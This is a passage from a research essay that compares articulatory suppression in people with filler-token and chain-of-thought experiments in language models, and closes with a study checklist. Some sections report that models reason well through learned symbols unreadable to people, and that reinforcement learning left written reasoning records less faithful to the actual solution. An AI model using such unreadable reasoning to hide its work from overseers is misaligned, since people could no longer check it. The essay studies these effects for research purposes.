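| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Another type without loops | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors with few branches | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
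| Open, cave-like | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The shuffled records were as useful as the correct ones. When the models trained on them solved a maze, the record they wrote was never a valid search of that maze. In a second set of models, trained on mazes that could contain loops, the model trained on shuffled records solved 89.1% of test mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct records. The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. The model trained on correct records improved to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

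The text kept the same form and feedback was still present, but the text was no longer connected to the problem. A model can therefore benefit from intermediate text even if the text doesn't correctly describe how to solve the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the meaning people see in such text isn't what makes it effective.

That conclusion may not extend to models that learned from ordinary language. In the shuffled data, the mazes didn't help predict the records paired with them, so a model could at most learn to write a plausible record unrelated to the maze it was given. Such a record is close to self-generated filler, and the model may have worked out the route in its hidden states while writing it. The records may also have helped during training, by teaching the model how squares in a maze connect. A model trained with equally long rows of dots would help distinguish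 these explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

The better words predict the answer in training, the more a model presumably learns to rely on them. This would explain why mistakes mislead a model trained on human text, while a model trained on shuffled records can do well with nonsense. It also fits an experiment in which Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the records. Shuffling a small proportion lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the proportion approached 100%. A model trained on mostly correct records would learn to rely on them, so a few wrong ones could lower its accuracy.

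### Symbols that people can't read

Researchers can also remove readable words while keeping token feedback. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models 64 new tokens that meant nothing at first. Before each answer, the model had to write a sequence of up to 128 tokens drawn from this set.

To give the tokens a use, the researchers first showed the model a question, a written chain of thought, a sequence of the new tokens and the answer. They masked its attention so that the answer could draw on the written reasoning only through the new tokens. Next, they trained the model to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of these two steps, they used reinforcement learning to reward sequences that led to good answers.

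| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average tokens written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause tokens before the answer | 78.6% | 142 |
| Answers without reasoning | 85.8% | 394 |
| New symbols, before reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 173 |
| New symbols, after reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 1,522 |
| Written reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

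With the symbols, the model came within 2 points of its accuracy with written reasoning while producing less than a tenth as many tokens. So on these problems, most of the benefit of reasoning doesn't require text a person could follow. The model also scored 12 points higher with the symbols than with pause tokens at almost the same length, so token count doesn't explain that difference.

The 12-point gap overstates what the symbols contribute, because the model with symbols also had reinforcement learning and learned from written reasoning. In a fairer comparison, before either model had reinforcement learning, the model with symbols beat the one trained on answers alone by only 2.2 points. The experiment also can't separate content from feedback, because the model's choice of symbol can carry an intermediate result to later positions, as a written "33" would.

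To test whether the order of the symbols mattered, Ramji and colleagues shuffled them before the model answered. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. They see this as compelling evidence that the model combines the symbols in a meaningful order, somewhat like a language. But Brauer and colleagues found that scrambling a count unrelated to the question lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by about 10 points. An unfamiliar order can evidently disrupt a model even when the sequence carries no information about the question. Swapping whole sequences between questions would be a better test, because each sequence would keep its familiar order. If the symbols carry information about a particular question, giving the model another question's sequence should shift its answer towards the solution to that other question.

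### Repeating the question

Repeating the question adds tokens that are relevant but contain no new information. The experimenter supplies the repetition, so the model doesn't generate tokens that it can read back before it answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared single and repeated prompts in 70 tests of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models that had been told not to reason. Repetition won 47 of the tests and lost none. When the models could reason, repetition made little or no difference.

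One explanation is that a model processes text in order. If a question lists some numbers before giving the rule for choosing one, the model first processes the numbers without the rule. Repeating the question adds extra positions, as filler does, but it also puts a copy of the numbers after the rule, so the model can use the rule when it processes them again.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024), however, reports that repeating the question neither helped nor harmed models on three sets of factual questions. It repeated the question within the prompt, while the later experiment repeated the whole prompt, and the two also used different models and tasks. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

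Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on the 907 competition problems with either repetition or filler, so readable, relevant text had no advantage over counting for this model. Some weaker models, including Qwen3-235B, benefited more reliably from repetition. They may find it easier to use extra positions that contain the problem, or they may gain only because the second copy lets them read the numbers after the rule. An experimenter could test this by putting the rule before the numbers in the original question. If reading order explains the benefit, repetition should then help much less.

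Repeating the question can improve a model's answers without adding any information, so improvement doesn't require new information. But Opus 4.5 gained far more from reasoning than from repetition, so a chain of thought may not work the same way.

### Giving people words to say

Psychologists can ask people to say something useful instead of a meaningless syllable. In an experiment that Thomas Goschke published in 2000, people alternated between identifying a letter and identifying its colour. In the pause before each trial, some named the next task and others said an irrelevant word. Switching tasks slows people down, but a long pause normally reduces the slowdown because it gives them time to prepare. The long pause helped people who named the next task, but not those who said an irrelevant word.

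Both groups were talking, so the difference between them must come from whether the word was about the task. But naming the task was no better than staying quiet, perhaps because the quiet group was already reminding itself silently. These results fit Emerson and Miyake's finding that suppression does more harm when there is no printed cue, and they narrow the useful content to the name of the next task.

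Naming can also help people remember what they see. Souza and Skóra reported in 2017 that people remembered colours more accurately when they named them aloud. *Cognitive aging and verbal labeling in continuous visual memory* describes a later experiment with 30 younger and 30 older adults. On each trial, they saw four coloured circles for just under a second and then tried to reproduce the colours from memory. They did 50 trials in silence, 50 while naming the colours aloud and 50 while repeating "ba-ba-ba". Naming improved memory in both age groups.

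If people remember less while saying "ba-ba-ba" than in silence, they may have been naming the colours to themselves when silent, although the effort of speaking could also explain the difference. If they remember more while naming the colours aloud than in silence, the names help beyond whatever people do on their own. Effort is a poor explanation for that improvement, because finding four colour names in a second is harder than staying quiet. Adding words is therefore a useful complement to suppression.

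Souza, Overkott and Matyja (2021), in *Categorical distinctiveness constrains the labeling benefit in visual working memory*, found that naming colours helps memory less when the names don't distinguish the items well, as when two different shades are both called "blue". If naming helped only by making people look carefully at each colour, the choice of names shouldn't matter much. *Verbal Encoding Strategies in Visuo-Spatial Working Memory* cites further evidence that more specific descriptions of colours and shapes lead to better memory, but adds that describing things can also bias what people recall. Someone who stores a greenish blue as "blue" might later remember it as a more typical blue than it was.

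Labels also seem to help memory only if people can connect them to what they see. In *Limits of Verbal Labels in Cognition*, Chung, Williams and colleagues asked people to remember details of shapes made from real objects but altered so that nobody could recognise them. Telling people what kind of object each shape came from didn't improve their memory. But Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland found in 2007 that people learned to sort new objects better when the categories had names, even though the names were redundant. The two tasks require people to retain different things, and a name may help people group objects that share features without helping them remember the exact details of a single shape.

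Being able to use words doesn't always help people. In *Opportunity for verbalization does not improve visual change detection performance*, Sense, Morey and colleagues (2016) studied a common test of visual memory, in which people judge whether a display has changed. Articulatory suppression is a standard precaution in this test, but people scored no better when they were free to verbalise. They may have had no time to name things, or the names may not have captured the changes. Allowing people to use words is also a weaker manipulation than requiring them to, since some may not bother.

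### The meaning of the repeated word

The word repeated in a suppression experiment is chosen to be irrelevant to the task, but it can still have a meaning. If suppression disrupts memory by introducing a competing meaning, repeating a colour word should interfere with memory for colours more than repeating an unrelated word does. If it disrupts memory by occupying speech, the two words should interfere about equally.

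Debi Roberson and Jules Davidoff tested this in 2000. People saw a colour and, after a delay, had to pick it out of a pair of similar colours. They normally do better when the two colours have different names, such as blue and green, than when both count as blue. Verbal interference during the delay removed this advantage, whether or not the interfering words were colour names. Piccardi and colleagues also found no effect of meaning in 2020.

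These results suggest that people lost the advantage because they couldn't keep the name of the colour in mind, and that repeating other words interfered by occupying speech. They also make it less worrying that what people repeat differs in meaning between experiments, though differences in length, pace and familiarity could still matter.

The evidence is thin, though. De Livio and colleagues found few experiments that directly compare different kinds of repeated material. They also point out that when people speak, a word's meaning becomes available slightly before its sound, so a meaningful word could interfere in ways that a meaningless syllable can't. An effect of meaning might be easiest to detect in a task where the repeated word is a possible answer. Someone adding a column of numbers while repeating "seven" may well make different mistakes from someone repeating "the", even if both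 make equally many.

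## Whether the two designs separate content from computation equally well

Suppression and filler look like versions of the same test because one argument seems to justify both:

1. The experimenter removes the verbal content.
2. The comparison keeps everything else that affects performance.
3. The remaining difference therefore measures what the content contributed.

The remaining difference is the selective effect in people (the difference between repeating a word and tapping) and the remainder in models (the difference between a chain of thought and filler). Neither premise is fully true in either field. But a psychologist can reduce the main error by choosing a better control task, while no choice of filler can restore the serial steps a model loses when filler replaces its chain of thought.

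### What the interventions remove

Repeating a syllable may leave some inner speech intact, whereas a row of inserted dots certainly contains no written reasoning.

However, a model's hidden states can still contain the information that the missing words would have expressed. In the problem with bec and cad, a written solution would include 100, 79 and 158. Brauer and colleagues looked for the corresponding numbers in the hidden states at the filler positions when DeepSeek V3 solved such problems. The number corresponding to 79 was among the ten strongest readings in 97% of cases, the one corresponding to 158 in 93%, and the one corresponding to 100 in 64%.

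Filler therefore stops the model from writing 79 down but not from computing it. The same numbers appear when the model answers directly. The remainder measures how much it helps to have results in the text rather than only in hidden states. Similarly, someone under suppression who can't silently say "minus" may still know that subtraction comes next.

A number that can be read from a hidden state may also have no effect on the answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had models count identical items, such as a long row of a's. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan could read the running count from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, but changing the readable part of that state almost never changed the answer. Changing the readable part at the positions of the items, midway through the layers, did affect the answer in three of the models.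 Brauer and colleagues' transplants pass the stricter test of showing an effect on the answer, because swapping the hidden states at the dots changed it. Researchers cannot make an equivalent swap in a person who is repeating "the" during articulatory suppression.

### What the comparisons keep

Someone adding a column of numbers while repeating "the" can still take one step after another, with no limit on the number of steps. Suppression does make the running total harder to remember, and it adds effort. By contrast, a model given filler dots has no second task to perform, but it can't write down a result and then read it back.

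Both interventions thus break Woodward's condition that nothing else should change, and they break it differently. Leaving interactions aside:

Selective effect = harm from losing the words + (load of repeating − load of tapping)

Remainder = benefit of the words + benefit of token feedback + harm from strange filler

An experimenter can change the bracket in the first line by making the tapping faster. Suppose that losing the words slows card sorters by 9 seconds, and that the effort of repeating a word slows them by 3 seconds more than the effort of tapping. The selective effect is then 12 seconds, which overstates the harm from losing the words. If the experimenter speeds up the tapping until its effort slows the sorters by 3 seconds more than repeating does, the selective effect falls to 6 seconds. The experimenter doesn't know the true figure of 9, but if a separate test shows that tapping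 is now the harder task, losing the words must slow the sorters by at least 6 seconds.

The second line has no such remedy, because no change to the dots separates the words from token feedback.

It may not make sense to divide the remainder between content and serial computation, because the benefit depends on both together, much as a rectangle's area depends on its width and height. Token feedback is only useful if the token carries a result, and the words contain the results of serial work that the model has already done. If an experimenter pastes in a model's own earlier reasoning, the model computes the same hidden states as when it wrote that text, apart from rounding. It should then do equally well, although it writes nothing before its answer.

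### Load without a second task

Effort can explain why people slow down under articulatory suppression, because they have limited attention and must use it to keep speaking, keep up the pace and remember to do both. Prefilled dots require no such effort from a model, and all its layers still run at the answer position however many dots there are.

Reading the dots may still interfere somewhat with the model's work. Brauer and colleagues found that the dots draw attention away from the question. The layers at each position also predict the next token, even when the experimenter has already supplied it, so filler that is hard to predict might leave less capacity for the problem. But the tapping condition controls for the effort of doing two tasks at once, and a model that reads filler isn't dividing its effort that way.

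Researchers can give models a real second task. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems of each type. In some conditions, the model also had to remember three words, count how often a keyword appeared or do arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy.

| Main task | No second task | Remember words | Count a keyword | Do arithmetic |
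| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths word problems | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of relations | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Completing analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Most of the second tasks lowered accuracy, but remembering three words had no effect on the maths problems. This may be because a model can look back at the words in its prompt, whereas a person has to keep rehearsing them. A memory task that is demanding for people may therefore be a poor way to load a model.

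The second task may not account for all of the losses, because it usually made the prompt longer, and extra text can hurt performance by itself. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) compares a single task, a noisy version of the single task and a dual task. Most of the models did about equally badly in the noisy and dual conditions, so the second task seems to have added little. The exception was GPT-4o, which on four of six sentence types was least accurate on implausible sentences in the dual condition.

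Dai and Fan came closest to the human design. They measured how many identical items a model could count before it usually got the total wrong, first with no other task and then with another task placed before the items. Their control tasks were a grid puzzle whose answer was printed in the prompt and a question about a passage, both matched in length to the tasks being tested. With these controls, the two models they tested could count 90–103% as far as they could with no other task. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of pointers and count, it got only 67% as far, in all five repetitions.

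The other results were weaker. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell to 81% when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but this was not clearly different from its 91% with a control of the same length. A different second task seemed to lower counting scores by 36% in one model and 28% in the other, but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated the measurement five times. They conclude that second tasks can interfere with counting, but they do not conclude that the two draw on a shared resource.

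Sonnet 5 also showed a trade-off familiar to psychologists. While applying the grid rule, it counted 89% as far as when it only counted, but it got the grid right only 65% of the time. Someone who looked only at the counting would have underestimated the interference, as would an experimenter who ignored how often a person stopped saying "the".

### Familiar and random sequences

The same kinds of sequences seem to be harmless in both literatures. People can repeat "the" or count to six with little loss to their reasoning, but producing random numbers disrupts it badly. DeepSeek V3 did better with dots, counting and the alphabet than with scrambled numbers or letters. Familiar sequences may run automatically in both cases while random ones use up capacity, but the similar results don't establish this.

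A person has to make up random numbers, whereas the model receives a finished sequence. A closer human equivalent of scrambled filler would be a recording of random numbers that the person can ignore.

The results don't match well either. Scrambled filler helped DeepSeek V3 less than ordered filler did, but it still beat a direct answer. In people, familiar sequences usually do some harm too, and the question is how much more harm random sequences do.

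In other models, familiarity doesn't predict the result. Baherwani and colleagues found that random numbers and the alphabet both lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication by 16 points, although few sequences are more familiar than the alphabet. The digits of pi raised accuracy by 1 point, and the code words pilots use for letters (alpha, bravo, charlie) lowered it to zero. For Qwen3-235B, random numbers lowered accuracy without worked examples and raised it with ten, whereas seeing ten solved multiplications would be unlikely to make random numbers easy for a person to produce.

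A better explanation for models is that filler affects how they process whatever follows it. When counting variables in code, Qwen3-235B benefited more from animal names than from Fibonacci numbers. Both fillers were irrelevant to the code and equally long, so the number of extra positions can't explain the difference. Fifty animal names followed by fifty Fibonacci numbers gave most of the benefit of animal names alone, but the reverse order was worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. Baherwani and colleagues also copied hidden states from the lower third of the model's layers in a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, which recovered over 90% of the difference between the two fillers.

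An experimenter could test the effort explanation by comparing a model's performance when it invents random numbers, under the rules people follow, with its performance when the same numbers are inserted for it. If inventing the numbers hurt performance much more, the similarity to people would be worth taking seriously.

### Failing to follow instructions

During articulatory suppression, people pause when they should be speaking, which shrinks the selective effect. In the filler-token test, models reason when they should be writing filler, and this shrinks the remainder. Both failures make the words look less important than they are.

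Models can also fail to produce the filler as instructed. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own dots in 1,300 attempts, it skipped them and answered immediately in 21% of attempts, wrote the wrong number in 7%, and reasoned in words in only 1%. Counting the skipped attempts as filler would make filler look less useful. The experimenter avoids all of these problems by prefilling the dots. Psychologists have no equivalent, because the person has to do the speaking.

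People and models may also solve the problem differently once the words are gone. Someone who normally talks through a rule might picture it instead, and get better at this over a hundred trials. A model doesn't learn from one prompt to the next unless researchers train it. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to give Qwen3-235B this kind of practice. The model came to prefer particular fillers, such as colours and fruits, but any advantage it gained from filler didn't last into testing. Training it on examples of filler followed by correct answers didn't help either.

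### Unfamiliar input

People should get used to the oddness of repeating "the" during a puzzle after a few practice trials. Odd text can affect models much more strongly. For example, animal names made Qwen3.5-397B stop following its answer format. In Dai and Fan's counting task, one leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by the section sign (§).

Answering directly can be unfamiliar to the model too. In another of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-235B learned to write reasoning about one question and then about a second, and they scored only the second answer. Accuracy was 96.5%, and it fell to 94.4% when they deleted the reasoning about the first question. Replacing that reasoning with a single random token fully restored accuracy. One token provides very little extra computation, so accuracy probably fell because the model was used to finding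 something in that place. A 2-point gain from filler tokens could arise the same way.

Odd filler might even help a model. To explain a puzzling result, a reader of *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* guessed that odd filler moved GPT-4 away from the habits of its later training, in which human ratings shape a model's replies, and back to more capable ones. Work by Zeru Shi and colleagues (2025) gives this guess some indirect support. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Shi's group attributed the gains from meaningless tokens to shifts in the model's activations, and reproduced the gains by intervening on the model as it ran.

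Instructing a model to write more or less has a similar problem. Wang and Reid point out that such instructions change the kind of reasoning the model writes as well as its length. An experimenter should therefore measure the length of the model's natural reasoning and match the number of dots to it, rather than ask for 200 tokens of reasoning to match 200 dots.

### What positive and null results support

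The weaknesses of the two designs make different results informative.

| Result | Suppression | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear difference after removing the words | People were using speech for the task, if the control task was at least as demanding | The model needed the words, token feedback or both |
| Little or no difference | People can manage without the speech that suppression blocked | Neither the words nor feedback added much beyond what filler gave |
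| Filler beats a direct answer | No usual equivalent | Something about the filler helped, though perhaps not computation on the problem |
| Filler doesn't beat a direct answer | No usual equivalent | This model gained nothing from this filler, prompt and task |

A positive result is more informative in people, provided the load is well matched, while a null result is more informative in models. If a model does as well with dots as with a chain of thought, and accuracy still has room to rise, we know that it did so without written words and without passing any intermediate result through the text. When people do as well under articulatory suppression as without it, it is always possible that they kept talking to themselves silently.

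If a model scores the same with filler tokens as with written reasoning, the filler may have helped as much as the reasoning, or the reasoning may have hardly helped at all, as on most of Lanham and colleagues' question sets. Distinguishing the two requires comparing these scores with the model's score when it answers directly, without reasoning or filler.

The table is cautious about positive filler gains because of the masking test, in which Qwen3-235B gained from filler that couldn't access the question.

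### Whether the designs are equivalent after all

The best case for treating the designs as equivalent comes from the task of adding a column of numbers. When a person adds 8 and 7, silently saying "fifteen" may be how the result reaches the next step. If so, inner speech is the person's own form of token feedback. Suppression then removes content and feedback together, just as filler does, and the selective effect mixes the two as much as the remainder does. The large drop in accuracy on long additions fits this account, as does the smaller drop when people could move numbered tokens as they added.

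Dai and Fan's counting experiments also support this view. They tested 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning didn't change the median number of items a model could count, though it used about 224 times as many tokens in the median case. Yet when they could write down the current value, three models could follow series of updates far longer than the rows they could count. Dai and Fan argue that a note such as "37 so far" is useless in a row of identical items because nothing marks where the model made it. Inner speech also seems to help people most when they have to keep track of something they can name. On this view, both designs measure how much it helps to put an intermediate result into words so that a later step can use it.

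The argument against treating the designs as equal is that people under suppression have other ways to pass on a result. They can picture a subtotal such as 15, keep it on their fingers or start the sum again, and people who repeated "the" still got more than a quarter of the long sums right. Suppression makes verbal rehearsal unreliable, whereas a standard model that outputs dots has no way to pass a result back to its first layer.

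The two views make different predictions about longer problems. If suppression is like filler, people repeating a syllable should fail beyond a certain number of steps, however much time they have. If suppression only makes intermediate results harder to remember, errors should increase gradually with each step, and extra time or a pencil should help. Emerson and Miyake's printed signs and the movable tokens suggest the second pattern, because both helped people while they kept speaking.

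The two designs don't seem to separate content from computation equally well. They have a similar purpose, and that similarity is a good source of ideas for experiments. But the selective effect from articulatory suppression and the remainder from filler tokens shouldn't be treated as two comparable estimates of how much words contribute to thinking. When the control task is demanding, the selective effect is the closer estimate.

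### Conditions each field could borrow

Researchers testing models could also use the loaded control. A filler study could include a second task and a control of the same length, as Dai and Fan's did, and score both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product was odd. Filler raised correct replies on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, and accuracy on the problems the model did multiply was the same as without the extra rule.

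Qwen3-235B's result on the same task looks more impressive but is less informative. Its score on odd products rose from 0% to 98.8% with filler, but it multiplied much less accurately. A model that replied "N/A" to everything would score 100% on the odd products, so the score on a second task is informative only alongside the score on the first.

Psychologists also use main tasks that don't need words, such as sorting by a printed rule. Counting identical items might be a similar task for models, since reasoning didn't help with it in the median case. If a model still did much better with a chain of thought than with filler, the filler was probably disrupting it. But reasoning helped or hurt individual models a lot on this task, so the experimenter should first check how it affects the model being tested.

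The condition most obviously missing from filler studies is token feedback without readable words. The existing methods fit into a table with two factors.

| | No token chosen by the model before the answer | Feedback before the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No readable reasoning | Prefilled filler | Learned symbols, or hidden states fed back as input |
| Readable reasoning | Reasoning supplied by the experimenter | Chain of thought |

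Ramji and colleagues used learned symbols. Baherwani and colleagues describe work by Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024), who fed the model's last hidden state at one position directly into the next as input. This gives the model a long serial chain with no words in it.

Neither method completes a clean factorial design. The symbols and hidden states can still encode a number such as 79, so the methods remove readable words without removing the information. Both wordless methods also require training, so the experimenter would be comparing differently trained models. The comparison would still be useful, because if wordless feedback brought accuracy close to that of a chain of thought, and filler in an equally trained model didn't, then little of the chain of thought's advantage over filler would depend on its words being readable.

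Psychologists could borrow the direct-answer condition from filler-token studies. People usually take as long as they like, so suppression studies rarely show how much extra time alone improves performance. An experimenter could make some people answer at once and give others exactly ten seconds, during which they would stay silent, tap or repeat a word. Suppose the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented).

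| Condition | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Answer at once | 40% |
| Ten seconds repeating a word | 50% |
| Ten seconds tapping | 62% |
| Ten seconds in silence | 70% |

A ten-second delay adds 10 points even when inner speech is largely blocked, which is the nearest human equivalent of a filler gain. The selective effect is 62 − 50 = 12 points, and the effort of tapping lowers scores by 8. Because the delay is fixed, people also can't make up for lost inner speech by taking longer.

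The ability to look for surviving content is harder to borrow. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes experiments in which a magnetic pulse to the brain produced larger responses in the lips when people imagined speaking than when they imagined hearing a voice. Lip responses would be hard to use during suppression because the lips are already moving. Brain activity may be more promising, since imagined speech and listening overlap mainly in language regions that aren't tied to hearing. But people in such experiments are typically told which words to imagine. To find out what someone says to themselves while solving a puzzle, researchers would also need independent evidence of what that person was thinking.

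### A checklist for new studies

Few studies will pass every item below. The first four matter most, because failing any of them can make words seem to have an effect when they don't, or hide a real effect.

| Check | In a suppression study | In a filler study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | Did the researchers record pauses and slowing on each kind of trial? | Did they prefill the filler, or report how often the model reasoned or skipped it? |
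| Match | Does the control task disrupt a wordless task at least as much as the verbal one does? | Is the filler as long in tokens as the reasoning it replaces? |
| Robustness | Does the effect survive a harder control task? | Does it survive other fillers and a different number of worked examples? |
| Room to change | Are scores well away from 0% and 100% in every condition? | The same, and does reasoning help on these problems at all? |
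| Comparison task | Does the effect shrink when a printed cue replaces the words? | Does the remainder shrink on problems where written steps shouldn't help? |
| Access to the problem | Did people speak while they read the problem, while they solved it, or both? | Does filler placed before the question also help, or filler that can't access it? |
| Lost data | Do the results change if the excluded people count? | Do they change if the discarded replies count? |
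| Precision | How large an effect do the data still allow? | The same, from a test that pairs the answers to each problem |
| Conclusion | Do the researchers distinguish using inner speech from needing it? | Do they distinguish the words from token feedback, and a filler gain from hidden reasoning? |
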